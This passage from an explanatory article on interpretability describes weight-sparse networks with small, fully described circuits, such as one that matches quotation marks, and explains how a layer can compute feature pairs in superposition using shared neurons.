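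Parameter decomposition addresses one of the main worries about transcoders, that they could introduce a separate mechanism, because its pieces add up to the network's real weights. But many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and the preference for few, simple pieces is an assumption about how networks are organised, much like the preference for few active latents.

### Networks with few connections

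Training a network to be interpretable might be easier than interpreting an ordinary one. Earlier attempts to do this by restricting activations reduced performance and, as Sharkey and colleagues note, did not prevent superposition. In November 2025, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons.

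They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with similar training loss.

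The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects whether a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. From this mechanism, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and they used this to make the network fail. A successful prediction of this kind is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

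Sparse networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of the same ability, and the researchers hadn't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger sparse networks did offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability. The researchers also tried training a sparse network to mirror an existing ordinary one, with maps between their activations at each layer. But explaining the ordinary network this way requires showing that both networks use the same mechanism, and transcoders have the same difficulty.

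### Computing in superposition

Sparse weights help partly because ordinary networks may perform many computations with the same neurons. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied how networks store features in superposition, and much less how a network could compute with features stored that way.

For a simple case, take 1,000 rare on-off features and suppose that a layer must detect every possible pair. There are 499,500 pairs, but 10,000 neurons can be enough. Connect each neuron to a random 100 of the features, so that it computes

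$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

where $S$ is its set of 100. To find out whether "blue" and "square" are both present, average the roughly 100 neurons connected to both. If those are the only active features, every one of these neurons outputs 1. If "blue" occurs with some third feature instead, only the neurons that happen to include the third feature respond, and the average is about 0.1. A threshold then separates the two cases.

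Each neuron in this layer contributes to detecting 4,950 pairs, and none detects a pair on its own. The scheme works only because few features are active at a time. A transcoder could learn one latent per pair and get the output right on ordinary inputs, but it would have 499,500 separate detectors where the network has 10,000 shared neurons. Their outputs would differ when many features were active at once, because interference would trigger false detections in the network but not in the transcoder.

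Mathematicians have started to work out the limits of such schemes. In 2024, Kaarel Hänni and others proved that a layer can detect all pairs of sparse features with far fewer neurons than features, even when the inputs are in superposition. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved that, for a broad class of tasks, $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The number of features that $n$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $n$, so a network can store far more features than it can compute.

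The existing theories of sparse dictionary learning don't use these results. They describe how well a dictionary fits a given set of activations, and they don't include the network's weights. Tang and colleagues' theorems cover transcoders, but not for a layer that computes new features. The crosscoder penalty on interactions includes the weights, but it counts the sharing of neurons as an error to reduce, whereas the pair-detecting layer uses that sharing to compute.
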